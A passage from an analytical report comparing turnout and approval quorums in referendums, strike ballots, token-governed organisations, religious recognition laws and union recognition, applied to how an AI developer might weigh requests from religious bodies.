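The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommends against both turnout and approval quorums. Its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* accepts an approval quorum only for matters of fundamental constitutional significance. The code gives an example in which 48% of electors favour a proposal, 5% oppose it and 47% intend to abstain. Under a 50% turnout quorum, the proposal passes if the opponents vote, because turnout is 53%, but fails if they stay at home, because turnout drops to 48%.

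Italy still has a participation quorum for referendums that repeal a law, which are valid only if more than half of eligible voters take part. In June 2025 Italians voted on five proposals, four on employment law and one to halve the ten years of residence required for citizenship. Each had already gathered the 500,000 signatures needed to reach the ballot. Turnout was only about 30%, so all five failed, although nearly nine in ten voters supported the employment proposals and about 65% supported the citizenship one. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, who opposed the proposals, went to a polling station but declined to take the ballot papers, and politicians in her coalition urged people to abstain.

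The yes votes came from roughly a quarter of the electorate on employment and a fifth on citizenship. Under a 25% approval quorum, the employment proposals would have been close to the threshold and the citizenship proposal would have clearly failed. The 70% of the electorate who did not vote included opponents who followed the government's advice and people who weren't interested. The count does not distinguish between these groups, so it does not establish that the boycott defeated a popular majority.

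A boycott also makes voting less secret, as Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães mention. When one side tells its supporters to stay at home, neighbours can guess how anyone seen at the polling station is voting. The risk is greater in a small religious community whose leaders want a consultation to fail.

An earlier Italian vote shows how much the electoral roll matters. In 1999 a proposal to change the electoral law won about 91% of the votes but failed because turnout was 49.6%. If just 1% of those on the roll had died or could not be reached, turnout among the rest would have been 50.1%. Italy requires a quorum for referendums on ordinary laws but not for those on constitutional amendments, one of which passed in 2001 on a turnout of 34%. This is the reverse of what the Venice Commission would accept.

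### Strike ballots in Britain

Britain has used both a turnout quorum and an approval quorum for strike ballots. The Trade Union Act 2016 required at least 50% of the union members entitled to vote to take part. In six important public services, including health, education and transport, at least 40% of those entitled to vote also had to support the strike, according to the government's factsheet *Repeal of the Trade Union Act 2016*. If turnout was exactly 50%, a strike in those services needed the support of 80% of those who voted.

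Parliament decided in 2025 to abolish both rules, but so far only one has ended. The 40% rule does not apply to ballots that opened on or after 18 February 2026, according to the government's guidance *Trade union law*. (A similar 40% rule for ballots on recognising a union ended in April.) Section 68 of the *Employment Rights Act 2025* repeals the 50% turnout rule, but the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, notes that this section is not yet in force and has no confirmed start date.

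The turnout rule still applied on 4 December 2026, when *Union leaders urge business secretary to scrap 50% turnout rule* (Mahmood, 2026) reported that two large unions were pressing the government to end it. The government first wants to assess how "non-postal balloting" affects participation. Unions have only been able to hold strike ballots electronically or at the workplace since 25 August, according to Brightmine's *Electronic and workplace balloting for industrial action*. Waiting for evidence is reasonable, since low turnout in a postal ballot may partly reflect the trouble of returning a form. But Britain has meanwhile dropped its approval quorum and kept its participation quorum, which is the wrong way round if Maniquet and Morelli are right.

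Four ballots from 2026 show the consequences. Two involved senior hospital doctors in England. Consultants voted for strikes by 76% on a turnout of 51.5%, as Tonkin (2026) reports in *Consultants demand talks following mandate to strike*. Specialist, associate specialist and specialty (SAS) doctors voted for them by 90%, but their turnout was 42%, according to NHS Employers' *Consultants and SAS doctor ballot outcome* (2026). The third took place at the Department for Education and appears in Civil Service World's *DfE strike ballot fails to hit 50% turnout threshold* (2026). The fourth, at the University of Sheffield, comes from Sheffield UCU's *Industrial action ballot result* (2026). Multiplying turnout by the share in favour gives approximate support among everyone entitled to vote:

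| Ballot | Turnout | In favour, among voters | In favour, among all entitled to vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 51.5% | 76% | 39% | Passed |
| SAS doctors | 42% | 90% | 38% | Failed |
| University of Sheffield | 50.44% | 67.6% | 34% | Passed |
| Department for Education | 39.2% | 74.7% | 29% | Failed |

The SAS doctors' ballot had more support among eligible voters than the Sheffield staff's, but the doctors' ballot failed and Sheffield's passed because more opponents voted at Sheffield. About 16% of eligible voters there opposed a strike, and if one in thirty of these opponents had not voted, turnout would have fallen below 50%. An approval quorum between 35% and 37% would have reversed both results.

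A union that misses the quorum can ballot its members again. Staff at the Foreign Office missed it with a turnout of 48.4%, then passed in a second ballot. A repeat gives people who forgot to vote another chance, but it takes the union time and money.

In a very small group, one person can decide whether a quorum is met. *Ballot results December 2026* (2026), published by the civil service union PCS, includes the Attorney General's Office, where four people could vote. Two did, both in favour, which exactly met the 50% quorum. If either had not voted, the ballot would have failed. The results count spoiled papers towards turnout, so a voter can help make the vote valid without choosing a side.

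### Quorums in token-governed organisations

In online organisations that use token voting, most holders never vote, so quorums tend to be low. Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, has one billion tokens and required 40 million votes in favour, an approval quorum of 4%. Its first formal vote, in October 2020, was on a proposal to lower the quorum to 30 million. According to Uniswap's voting record, the proposal received about 39.6 million votes in favour and 0.7 million against. It failed despite 98% support because it was about 400,000 votes short of the quorum.

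Voters cast a total of about 40.3 million tokens. If the 40 million threshold had been a participation quorum, which counts all votes, the proposal would have passed, but only because opponents' votes brought the total above the threshold. Critics had warned that a lower quorum would let a couple of large holders pass proposals almost by themselves, so the proposal's narrow failure may have benefited Uniswap.

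In July 2024, an organised group met the quorum at Compound, a similar lending service. Compound had ten million tokens and also set its quorum at 4%, or 400,000 votes in favour. Proposal 289 was to place 499,000 tokens, then worth about $24 million, in an investment scheme run by a group of large holders. According to Compound's record, it passed by about 682,000 votes to 634,000, so fewer than 7% of all tokens supported it. After an outcry, the group agreed to cancel the proposal in return for talks on a different scheme.

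The two cases show why it is hard to choose a quorum when most people are inactive. A 4% quorum blocked a proposal that almost every voter supported, but allowed one that nearly half of the votes opposed. AI services also have many dormant accounts, so a quorum counted among all accounts would be hard to set for the same reason.

### Whether the members who answer can speak for the rest

For an AI developer, a quorum could test whether the few members who answered a consultation can speak for those who did not. Suppose the religious body has two million enrolled members and asks them whether the assistant should observe the rest day by default for all of them. Only 60,000 reply, or 3%, and 80% of those say yes. Without assuming anything about the silent members, the developer can work out the limits of support:

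lowest possible support = response rate × share in favour = 0.03 × 0.80 = 2.4%

highest possible support = 1 − (response rate × share against) = 1 − (0.03 × 0.20) = 99.4%

The 48,000 favourable replies would pass many thresholds for entry, but they show almost nothing about what the membership as a whole wants. Raising the lower limit above 50% would require an approval quorum of more than half the members. Organised unions didn't reach that level in any of the four British ballots above, so few religious bodies could expect to reach it by inviting replies.

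Seven hundred answers from a random sample can be better evidence than 60,000 from volunteers. The developer, or somebody both sides trust, could draw 1,000 names from the roll and follow them up until 700 have answered. If 80% of these say yes, support in the sample is at least 56%, even if all 300 who didn't answer are opposed. After allowing about three percentage points for sampling error, that is still a majority of the whole membership. This depends on a high response rate. If only half the sample replies and 80% of them say yes, the lower limit falls to 40%, which is too low to establish majority support.

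How much evidence the developer needs depends on how the decision affects members who did not respond. If each believer has to switch the rest-day setting on, nothing changes for those who did not respond, so no quorum is necessary. If the setting comes on automatically for everyone on the roll, the people who responded have decided for the rest, and there is a good case for an approval quorum, preferably tested on a sample. If the body wants a change for all users, meeting its own quorum can show that its members support the request, but cannot authorise the change for users who had no vote.

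A participation quorum seems a poor choice in all of these cases, because members who dislike the proposal could defeat it by not taking part. A consultation that misses an approval quorum can still be useful as advice, as the Portuguese votes on abortion were. The developer could offer the setting to members who want it and leave the default unchanged.

The developer should also freeze each body's membership list before the consultation starts. A body has a reason to keep lapsed members on its list if it must prove it has 50,000 members, and a reason to remove them if it needs approval from 25% of its members. If the developer uses the same list for both tests, keeping lapsed members to pass the first makes the second harder to pass.

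## Membership minimums for recognising religions

Many European states require a religion to show a minimum number of members before they recognise it. Recognition can bring legal personality, which lets a group own a building, open a bank account, hire staff and sue in its own name. It can also bring privileges, such as subsidies, religious lessons in state schools, and chaplaincy in prisons and the armed forces.

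A congregation without legal personality can meet and pray, but somebody has to own the building on its behalf, and a dispute may follow when that person dies or leaves. Letting the congregation own the building costs the state almost nothing. Subsidies cost public money and religious lessons take up school time, so the state has more reason to ask how many people would benefit. An AI developer can similarly choose between registering a group, so that it can file requests and get answers, and changing the system at the group's request.

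### Two steps or one

Austria and Czechia grant the two entitlements separately. In Austria, 300 members are enough to become a registered religious community, according to Taylorian's *Recognition & Registration of Religions in Austria, Czechia, Hungary & Slovakia* (2026). The higher status of "religious society" generally requires membership of 0.2% of the population and 20 years' existence, including ten as a registered community.

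Slovakia's ombudsman described the Czech rules in *Návrh na začatie konania o súlade právnych predpisov* (Dobrovodský, 2026), his challenge to his country's law before its Constitutional Court on 12 May 2026. A Czech religion becomes a legal person with the signatures of 300 adults, who may be citizens or foreigners with permanent residence. After ten years of registration, during which it must report on its activities and finances, it can apply for special rights if its adult adherents make up at least 0.1% of the population.

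In Slovakia, a religion gains legal personality and privileges together if it has at least 50,000 adult members who are both citizens and permanent residents, and gains neither if it has fewer.

| Country | For legal personality as a religion | For the main privileges |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 300 members | 0.2% of the population and 20 years' existence |
| Czechia | 300 adults | 0.1% of the population (10,524 adults) and ten years' registration |
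| Slovakia | 50,000 adult citizens | The same 50,000 |

Relative to population, Slovakia requires more than 300 times as many people as Czechia for legal personality and about nine times as many for privileges.

Hungary has four tiers of religious community, which Taylorian lists as religious associations, listed churches, registered churches and established churches. Taxpayers can direct 1% of their income tax to a community in any tier. This funding hardly needs a membership minimum, because a group with few supporters receives little money. Only the top two tiers qualify for an extra state subsidy, and the highest also depends on a decision by the National Assembly about cooperation with the state, so a religion with plenty of members can still need political goodwill.

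### Testing organisation instead of size

Sweden's civil law requires only enough people to form an association's board, usually three to five, according to OSCE/ODIHR's *Guidelines on the Legal Personality of Religious or Belief Communities* (2014). Dutch law is similarly lenient about numbers. A religious organisation is a legal person there without state recognition if its activities revolve around religion, it has a discernible structure, and it wants to present itself as a church.

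The monastery of twelve from the first section would easily pass tests like these. An organisational test is also easy to fake, since three people can form a board in an afternoon. That hardly matters if they gain only the right to open a bank account. It would matter if they gained a subsidy, because passing the test is no evidence that anybody else wants what the board is asking for.

### The 2014 guidelines

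ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), published the guidelines jointly with the Venice Commission. The OSCE's members include the European states and the United States. The guidelines treat legal personality as part of religious freedom and privileges as something a state may choose to offer. A state may set extra requirements only for privileges, and those requirements must be proportionate and non-discriminatory.

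For legal personality, OSCE/ODIHR advise against three requirements that matter here:

- "an excessive minimum number of members", because it makes life unnecessarily difficult for new and small communities;
- a lengthy existence in the country, because it holds back religions that have only recently arrived;
- an application signed by every member, with full names, dates of birth and addresses.

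The guidelines do not define "excessive", but they also advise that legal personality should be no harder for a religion to obtain than for other kinds of group, which could serve as a measure. Under that test, a country that lets three people register a chess club should not require 300 for a church. Even the Austrian and Czech minimums then look high, unless a smaller congregation can register as an ordinary association and worship under that form.

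The warning about personal details applies especially to Slovakia, where each of the 50,000 required members must sign a declaration giving their name, address and national identity number. A religion with exactly 50,000 eligible members would have to give the state a complete list of them. Privacy-preserving checks like those discussed earlier could confirm the number without one.

### Thirty years in Austria

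For Jehovah's Witnesses in Austria, delay was a bigger obstacle than the membership minimum. They first asked for recognition in September 1978, and the minister did not reply. They asked again in 1987. Two of the country's highest courts then each declined to hear a complaint about the minister's failure to reply, until the Constitutional Court decided in 1995 which of them had to hear it. The minister finally refused recognition in 1997, citing the Witnesses' unclear internal organisation and negative attitude towards the state. The Constitutional Court quashed that decision as arbitrary. By then a new law had created the lower tier, and in July 1998 the Witnesses became a legal person.

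In *Case of Religionsgemeinschaft der Zeugen Jehovas and Others v. Austria* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that this 20-year delay had violated the Witnesses' freedom of religion. Austria argued that they could have set up an ordinary association in the meantime. The court accepted that smaller auxiliary associations had helped to some extent, but not that these could make up for such a long period without legal personality. It also found violations of the ban on discrimination and the right to a fair trial.

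The Witnesses had applied for the higher status on 22 July 1998, eleven days after they gained the lower one. The minister refused because they had not yet been a registered community for ten years. They said that they were the fifth-largest religious community in Austria and had more than enough members. They also pointed out that a special law had recognised the Coptic Orthodox Church in 2003, although it had been registered only since 1998. Under the higher status, donations were tax-deductible up to €100 a year, clergy were exempt from military service, and the law presumed the religious society competent to run private schools. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Jehovas Zeugen in Österreich v. Austria*, the Witnesses obtained this status on 7 May 2009, more than 30 years after their first request.

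A waiting period has some merit as a condition for privileges. A rich sponsor can buy thousands of signatures in a few months but cannot buy a ten-year record of public activity, and the wait gives the authorities time to see how a group behaves. However, it also delays privileges for sincere new groups. A developer would have to count the years a group has existed elsewhere, because ChatGPT only turned four in November 2026 and requiring ten years on the service would exclude every group.

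### How Slovakia reached 50,000

From 1992 a religion in Slovakia needed the backing of 20,000 adult residents to be recognised, but they did not have to be members. Three religions qualified: Jehovah's Witnesses in 1993, the New Apostolic Church in 2001 and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints in 2006. In 2007 Parliament required that the 20,000 be members and citizens, and in 2017 it raised the number to 50,000. Members must also declare that they know the basic articles of the faith.

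The switch from supporters to members may have mattered as much as the higher number. In the 2021 census, only five of the 18 registered religions had more than 50,000 adherents, and the largest of the other 13 had 18,553. The three religions that had qualified under the 1992 rule were all among those 13, so each had fewer than 20,000 adherents despite having passed a test of 20,000 supporters. They may have shrunk since they registered, but more likely many of the people who signed were sympathisers rather than members.

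Few unregistered religions could pass the present test. *Napadol som na ústavnom súde podmienky registrácie cirkví* (2026), a press release from the ombudsman (Verejný ochranca práv), reports that 57,248 people in the census, including children, followed a faith without a registered church. Even if they all belonged to one religion, 87% of them would have to be adult citizens with permanent residence who were willing to sign.

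### The state's case and the 2010 ruling

The Slovak state helps to pay for registered religions, and its main argument for a membership minimum has always been about money. In 2008 the Prosecutor General asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the minimum, then 20,000 members. The resulting judgment, Ústavný súd Slovenskej republiky's *PL. ÚS 10/08-70* (2010), records the government's reply that if the state is to finance churches, it must be sure that they have real members and are not destructive cults or dubious businesses seeking subsidies.

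The government added that worship does not require registration. Believers can practise alone, in an informal community, or through a civil association, the ordinary legal form for clubs and societies. It also said that experts estimate about 50 non-traditional religious groups are active in Slovakia.

Smid (2026) reports in *State registration and recognition of religious or belief communities in Slovakia* that more recent defenders similarly want a religion to have a "demonstrable social base" before it receives state support and access to schools and chaplaincy. The reason he gives for counting only resident adult citizens is that they are more likely to meet their legal obligations and to know the teachings of the religion they have joined.

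One of the government's own examples counts against the minimum. The government imagined an "Atheist Church of Unbelievers" with the required 20,000 members that would register in order to live off public money. Because this church would meet the membership requirement, the government could reject it only by examining what it does.

The Constitutional Court upheld the minimum on 3 February 2010, with one judge dissenting, and adopted the government's arguments as part of its reasoning. The judges found that a minimum of 20,000 was not extremely disproportionate. They applied this test, rather than asking whether 20,000 was the best number, because believers could practise their religion without registering. They also rejected a complaint about members' privacy, noting that the public register leaves out names and identity numbers.

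This lenient standard depended on civil associations being a real alternative, which is doubtful. Slovak law excludes churches from the rules on civil associations. According to Dobrovodský, it also obliges the authorities to warn an association that carries out activities reserved for churches and to dissolve it if it continues. The association cannot appeal. The government conceded in the 2010 case that religious groups were registering as associations although the law did not cover them. It considered this harmless, and may have been right about how officials behaved, but a group that relies on their tolerance could be dissolved under a new minister.

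The Austrian judgment of 2008 had already cast doubt on ordinary associations as a substitute. In a separate case in 2023, the Slovak Constitutional Court described the registration procedure as the only way for unregistered churches to acquire legal personality, which is hard to reconcile with its 2010 ruling.

### The ombudsman's challenge

Dobrovodský's petition applies a proportionality test, which many European courts use to decide whether a law restricts a right too much. The restriction must have a clear basis in law. It must serve a permitted aim and be capable of achieving it. There must be no milder measure that would work about as well. The harm to the right must not outweigh the benefit.

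The Slovak rule passes on legal basis, since Parliament wrote the figure of 50,000 into the statute.

The only aim given in the official explanation for the 2017 increase was to stop speculative registrations by supposed churches whose main purpose was to obtain state money. Dobrovodský objects that the constitution allows limits on religious practice only to protect public order, health, morals or the rights of others, and that saving money is none of these. He recognises that the court may treat public funds as a matter of other people's rights. His evidence is more persuasive than his legal argument. When his office asked the Ministry of Culture for a list of all applications, the ministry did not mention rejecting any as speculative. A state that restricts a right to prevent abuse should be able to show that the abuse occurs, or at least that somebody has tried it.

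Dobrovodský then asks whether the minimum can achieve its aim. He admits that in theory it helps to protect public money, and that partial success normally satisfies this step of the test. But the rule keeps out sham churches only by keeping out almost every new church. The ministry has received no applications since 2010. In the press release, he asks whether the state is still regulating registration or has effectively made it impossible.

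The lack of applications is weaker evidence than it looks. About seven of those years came before the increase to 50,000, so the requirement of 20,000 members must already have discouraged people. A defender of the rule could also say that if it worked as a deterrent, we would expect no speculative applications. The census helps decide between these readings because it shows that hardly any sincere group could have applied either.

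Dobrovodský also complains that the law requires proof of 50,000 members before a religion may apply for registration. He argues that applying brings no subsidy, so barring applications cannot save any money. This seems a minor point, since an application that is bound to fail is worth little, except that a group that cannot apply also misses a legal protection. In the 2023 case, the Constitutional Court held that unregistered churches have constitutional protection against state interference in their internal affairs while their registration is under way.

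The petition's most convincing argument is that milder measures are available. The ministry must already check whether each applicant threatens public order, health or other people's rights, and it can cancel the registration of a church that breaks the law. Churches must account every year for the state money they receive, and subsidy fraud is a crime. Above all, Slovakia could separate legal personality from privileges, as Czechia does. A small church that can own a building but cannot claim a subsidy costs the budget nothing, so a minimum for subsidies alone would protect the budget as well as the high minimum for legal personality does.

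Parliament has considered this option twice. A bill in 2023 would have created a category of "religious association" for groups of at least 150 people. Another in 2024 would have lowered the minimum for churches to 150 and treated their special rights separately. According to Smid, neither won enough support.

Dobrovodský does not weigh harm against benefit, because a law that fails one step fails the whole test. He also argues that 50,000 is too many even for privileges, though he accepts that the state may set some minimum for them. He relies on *Lajda and Others v. Czech Republic*, a case from when Czechia required 10,000 adults for registration. The European Court of Human Rights dismissed the complaint because the law had changed, but remarked that 10,000, or about 0.1% of the population, seemed disproportionately high. Slovakia's minimum of 50,000 is about 0.92% of its population.

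That remark did not decide the case, and it concerned registration. Czechia now sets almost the same minimum for special rights. A minimum of 10,000 members could be too high for the right to own a church hall and still reasonable for the right to teach in state schools. The argument against requiring 50,000 members for special rights, as Slovakia does, therefore needs other evidence, and the best comes from religions that never had to meet the minimum.

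### Older groups that never had to qualify

Religions that were operating in Slovakia with the state's consent on 1 September 1991 count as registered, whatever their size. Three more qualified between 1993 and 2006 and kept their status when the rules became stricter. As a result, 13 of the 18 registered religions had fewer than 50,000 adherents in 2021, and the smallest had 73.

Dobrovodský considers this discriminatory. A church of 73 people can receive state money and send chaplains into prisons, while a religion with centuries of history abroad and 40,000 Slovak members could not even become a legal person if it had arrived after 1991. The exemption also weakens the state's argument that privileges require a large social base, because 13 religions can hold them without one. The state needs to explain what harm would result from giving the same privileges to another small religion.

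Removing the exemption would be worse. Hungary's Church Act of 2011 stripped many religious communities of their church status and made them apply again. In *Magyar Keresztény Mennonita Egyház and Others v. Hungary* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights held that this violated the rights of the communities that complained. Taylorian notes that the judges regarded the new registration process as politically tainted, and that the judgment's consequences were still disputed ten years later. The 2014 guidelines call for transition rules that protect existing communities when a state changes its requirements.

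A state that raises its membership minimum has to choose between treating new groups worse than existing ones and taking rights away from groups that have relied on them, unless it sets a minimum that most recognised groups would meet. In Slovakia, only five of the 18 recognised groups would have met the minimum Parliament chose. AI companies may face the same difficulty because they now consult religious groups by invitation. A company that later introduces a formal minimum should first check how many of its invited groups would meet it.

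### Deciding whether two groups are one

A membership minimum also requires someone to decide where one group ends and another begins. Austria's 1998 law requires a religious community to have a name clearly distinguishable from those of existing communities and to set out the main principles of its faith. Taylorian argues that the Austrian system encourages officials to go further and judge whether a community is different enough from others to deserve its own status.

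*Föderation der Aleviten Gemeinden in Österreich v. Austria* (2024) concerned Austria's refusal to register an Alevi association as a religious community. Alevis are a religious minority with roots in Turkey, and they disagree among themselves about how their faith relates to Islam. Austria refused largely because the association's statutes resembled those of another group.

Officials have some reason to compare applicants, because otherwise the same 300 people could register five times under different names, and a splinter group could pass itself off as its parent. But similar statutes are poor evidence that two groups are the same. Religious schisms often begin with disputes over leadership or a single point of doctrine, and the two sides may keep nearly everything else in common. An official who rules that the difference is too small has taken a position on a religious question. The 2014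 guidelines advise states to limit themselves to a formal review and to leave beliefs and internal structure to the community.

Counting each person towards only one group at a time would prevent most of the abuse without requiring officials to study doctrine. If 300 people leave a larger body to join a smaller one, they evidently think the two are different. Officials would still need to compare the groups' names so that nobody joins the wrong one by mistake.

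An AI developer can often avoid deciding which religious body is the true church by comparing requests instead of groups. Suppose two bodies that regard each other as heretical both ask the assistant to observe a Saturday rest day. If both want the day to run from sunset to sunset, one setting will serve them both, and the developer can count their supporters together when deciding whether to build it. If one of them counts the day from midnight to midnight, the developer has two requests to assess.

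## Support thresholds for recognising trade unions

A trade union that wants to negotiate pay for a group of workers can ask the employer to recognise it. If the employer refuses, many countries let the union gain recognition anyway by showing enough support. That support is measured within the bargaining unit, the set of workers the union seeks to represent. The unit has to be defined for each case, whereas a state counting a religion's members can use its own residents as the base population.

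### Why the unit comes first

Suppose a company employs 1,000 people and a union has 120 members there, all of them in a department of 200. The union has 12% of the company and 60% of the department. If only its members support it, the choice of unit decides most of the tests that it might face:

| Test | Unit of 1,000 | Unit of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the unit are members (UK) | Passes (100 needed) | Passes (20 needed) |
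| 30% of the unit support a vote (US) | Fails (300 needed) | Passes (60 needed) |
| A majority of the whole unit | Fails (501 needed) | Passes (101 needed) |

A smaller unit makes the tests easier to pass, but it also reduces what the union can win. If the union wins in the department, it bargains only for those 200 people. Because the result binds only the base population, a union can't use support in a small unit to gain bargaining rights for a larger group.

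In the United States, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) first tries to get the union and the employer to agree on a bargaining unit. If they can't, a regional director holds a hearing and decides. The board looks for a "community of interest", such as similar work, pay and supervision. Under the statute, reproduced by OpenJurist, the extent to which employees have already organised "shall not be controlling", so a union cannot justify a unit merely by showing that its members work in it. The board changed its test in 2011, 2017 and 2022, and the weight it gives the union's proposal has depended on who runs it.

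If an employer and a union in Britain cannot agree on the bargaining unit, the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), an independent public body, decides. It considers whether the proposed unit is compatible with effective management and tries to avoid splitting a workforce into many small units.

Neither country lets the employer choose the bargaining unit, since the employer could pick one in which the union would lose. An AI developer has the same conflict of interest if it chooses the base population for a request addressed to itself. The unit rules suggest that a fair default is to count support among the people whose assistants would behave differently if the request were granted.

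### From signatures to exclusive representation

In the United States, union recognition usually starts with a showing of interest, which is evidence that at least 30% of the bargaining unit supports holding an election. Workers typically provide it by signing cards. Meeting the threshold entitles the union only to an election. The rule saves the government from running elections that the union has no real chance of winning.

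Signed union cards are a poor predictor of election results. Delie (2025), in *Misread*, a report critical of current union law, cites board figures showing that unions with cards from 50% to 70% of a unit won only 48% of their elections. Delie argues that this shows cards are less reliable than a secret ballot, and warns that workers can be coerced because they sign in public. But employers campaign between the signing and the vote, sometimes unlawfully, and the figures don't establish whether workers signed unwillingly or changed their minds later.

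According to the NLRB's *Conduct Elections*, a majority of votes cast decides the election. If two unions compete and no option, including "none", gets a majority, the top two go to a runoff. The winner becomes the exclusive representative of everyone in the unit, including those who voted against it, and the employer breaks the law by refusing to bargain with it.

An employer can skip the election by voluntarily recognising a union that shows majority support, for instance through signed cards. To protect workers from a deal made without their say, the employer must post a notice, and workers then have 45 days to petition for a vote. If no properly supported petition arrives, nobody can challenge the union's status for at least six months, and up to a year, after bargaining starts.

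### Workers who do not vote

The National Labor Relations Act gives exclusive status to representatives chosen "by the majority of the employees in a unit". Delie argues that this wording requires support from more than half of the unit, or at least a turnout of more than half, though American practice requires neither.

Current practice follows the reasoning in a 1930s railway case, decided under a similar law. Of 46 blacksmiths entitled to vote, 22 chose one union, 8 chose the existing one and 16 did not vote. The appeals court said that requiring a majority of all 46 would count the 16 non-voters as votes for the existing union, which the employer preferred. The Supreme Court agreed in 1937, adding that workers might not vote because the employer had coerced them.

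Delie replies that the court never explained why a minority blocking a union by not voting is worse than a different minority imposing one. He reports that 40% of private-sector unions in recent data won without majority support in their unit, and 20% won on a turnout below half. His most extreme case is in the last row below. The middle row comes from the Mackinac Center's *Unions should have to win the support of the workers they represent* (2026), which describes a request, made in a legal filing, that the board overturn the votes-cast rule.

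| Election | Turnout | In favour, among voters | In favour, among the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway blacksmiths | 65% | 73% | 48% |
| Constellation Energy | about 89% | 54% | 48% |
| Delie's extreme case | 15% | about 73% | 11% |

At Constellation the union won 87 of 160 votes, four short of a majority of the unit. That turnout would satisfy Delie's milder reading of the law, and the result hardly seems a tyranny of the minority. The case with 11% support fits that description better. An employer who can discourage voting should not benefit from every worker who stays at home, but an approval quorum somewhat below half the unit would have allowed recognition of the first two unions and not the third. Britain had such a rule, set at 40%, until April 2026.

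The board may still change the votes-cast rule. Law360's *New NLRB Challenge May Make Elections Tougher For Unions* places the challenge to that rule in the context of federal courts' growing scepticism about how agencies interpret statutes.

### The duty of fair representation

Under exclusive representation, workers who did not want the union can no longer choose another one to bargain for them. In return, the law requires the union to represent them fairly. This duty dates from *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad* (1944), in which a union of locomotive firemen that excluded Black workers from membership had used its exclusive status to negotiate agreements pushing them out of their jobs. The Supreme Court held that a union with the power to bargain for a whole class of workers must act for all of them without hostile discrimination.

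Under *Vaca v. Sipes* (1967), a union breaches this duty only if its conduct is arbitrary, discriminatory or in bad faith. Otherwise, it may settle or drop a worker's complaint, even one the worker would have won. Unions complain about the cost, since about half the states let workers in the unit pay the union nothing while it still has to represent them.

If a developer treated one religious body as speaking for all two million believers, the dissenters among them would need at least this much protection. Letting each believer opt out would protect them better. Most workplaces can't offer that, because an employer would struggle to run a separate pay scale for every worker who dislikes the union's deal, but an assistant can easily apply a different setting to each believer.

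### Where the Cemex doctrine stands

When an employer's illegal conduct during a campaign makes the vote a poor measure of workers' support, the board has to choose between holding a new election and relying on evidence of support from before the misconduct. Since *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co.* (1969), it has been able to order an employer to bargain if the union once had majority support and serious violations have made a fair election unlikely.

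In *Cemex* (2023) the board made such orders much easier to obtain. According to the law firm Proskauer, an employer who receives a demand for recognition has two weeks to accept it or petition for an election. If the employer then commits violations that frustrate a fair vote, the board by default drops the election and orders bargaining. According to the National Law Review, the board argued that the older approach had persistently failed workers who had already chosen a union.

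The *Cemex* doctrine survives, but not securely. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to enforce an order based on it. Dinsmore's *NLRB Asks Sixth Circuit to Revisit its Rejection of Cemex* explains that the court objected to the board making the rule while deciding a single case. The board asked for a rehearing in May. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order against Cemex itself by relying on *Gissel*, so it did not have to approve or reject the new doctrine (Bonett and McGovern, 2026, *Cemex Bargaining Orders Survive Two Appeals But Cemex Fate Remains Insecure*). On 19 October the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's challenge (Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review Bargaining Order In Cemex Case*).

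The board is now the bigger threat to the doctrine. By tradition it overrules a precedent only with three votes, and Republicans gained a third member in August 2026. Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* predicts that they will overrule *Cemex* once a suitable case arrives. The first precedent they overruled, in September, concerned workers' outbursts, so *Cemex* still appeared to be the board's rule in early December.

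For threshold design, the dispute is whether weaker evidence should count when the party receiving the claim has spoiled the better evidence. A developer that runs the only channel its users have for organising could easily spoil a count, for example by hiding the petition page.

### The British reform of April 2026

British unions applying to the CAC used to face three tests of support. At least 10% of the bargaining unit had to be members, and a majority had to be likely to favour recognition. If the CAC then ordered a ballot, the union needed a majority of the votes and support from at least 40% of the unit.

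According to the official notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), since 6 April 2026 unions no longer have to show that a majority is likely to support them, and the 40% rule no longer applies. Strike ballots have separate rules and keep their turnout quorum. The membership test is still 10%. The Act lets ministers change it to any figure from 2% to 10%, but the law firm Osborne Clarke notes that they must make new regulations first and have promised to consult. Another firm, Lewis Silkin, had told employers that 2% might be enough from April, but this did not happen.

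Consider a ballot in the department of 200. The union gets 75 votes and 35 people vote against.

- Under the old rule it needed more votes than its opponents and at least 80 votes (40% of 200). It had 37.5% of the unit, so it lost.
- Under the new rule it needs only more votes than its opponents. It wins by 75 to 35.

The old rule's 40% minimum made a difference only when turnout was below 80%, because at 80% a bare majority of the votes is already 40% of the unit. At a turnout of 60%, the union needed two thirds of the votes. The new rule has no such minimum, so a vote of 6 to 5 would win recognition for a whole unit of 200.

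Removing the likely-majority test may matter more than the ballot rule. Under the old law, a union with 120 members in a company of 1,000 had enough members to apply for recognition across the whole company, but it had to produce petitions or similar evidence of majority support before it could get a ballot. Now it can apply with its 12% and try to persuade the other workers during the campaign. Once the CAC decides a ballot is needed, the two sides have 20 working days to agree on the union's access to the workers, and the CAC can step in if they can't agree.

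The Act also fixes the size of the unit on the day the CAC receives the application. Without that rule, an employer could reduce the union's share from 12% to 9.2%, below the membership test, by hiring 300 more people. In 2023 the GMB union withdrew an application at Amazon's Coventry warehouse and accused the company of hiring to dilute the union's support, which Amazon denied. Fixing the unit prevents this tactic, but workers hired later cannot vote on a union that will bargain for them.

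Supporters of the reform argue that the 40% rule counted workers who did not vote as opponents. The law firm Lewis Silkin partly concedes this when it warns employers that they can no longer rely on apathy and low turnout. It objects that a determined minority could now win recognition for the entire workforce. But it thinks a union with so little support would struggle to put pressure on an employer, because few people would join a strike. Even a recognised union can only insist on bargaining over pay, hours and holiday.

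The worry about low turnout seems fair for the ballot but exaggerated for the membership test. Passing that test only lets a union apply for recognition, and opponents can still defeat it by voting. A modest approval quorum of perhaps 20% or 25% would have prevented the 6 to 5 result without bringing back much of the old problem.

The annual figures that Osborne Clarke cites end in March 2025, too early to measure the reform's effect. The CAC received 53 applications in the year to March 2023, 81 the next year and 63 the year after. Because applications varied this much under unchanged rules, a moderate increase after April 2026 would be weak evidence that the reform caused it. In a unit of 93 workers, the average size, a union needs ten members to pass the 10% test. If ministers chose 2%, it would need only two, and abolishing the test would be simpler.

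### Admitting several unions at once

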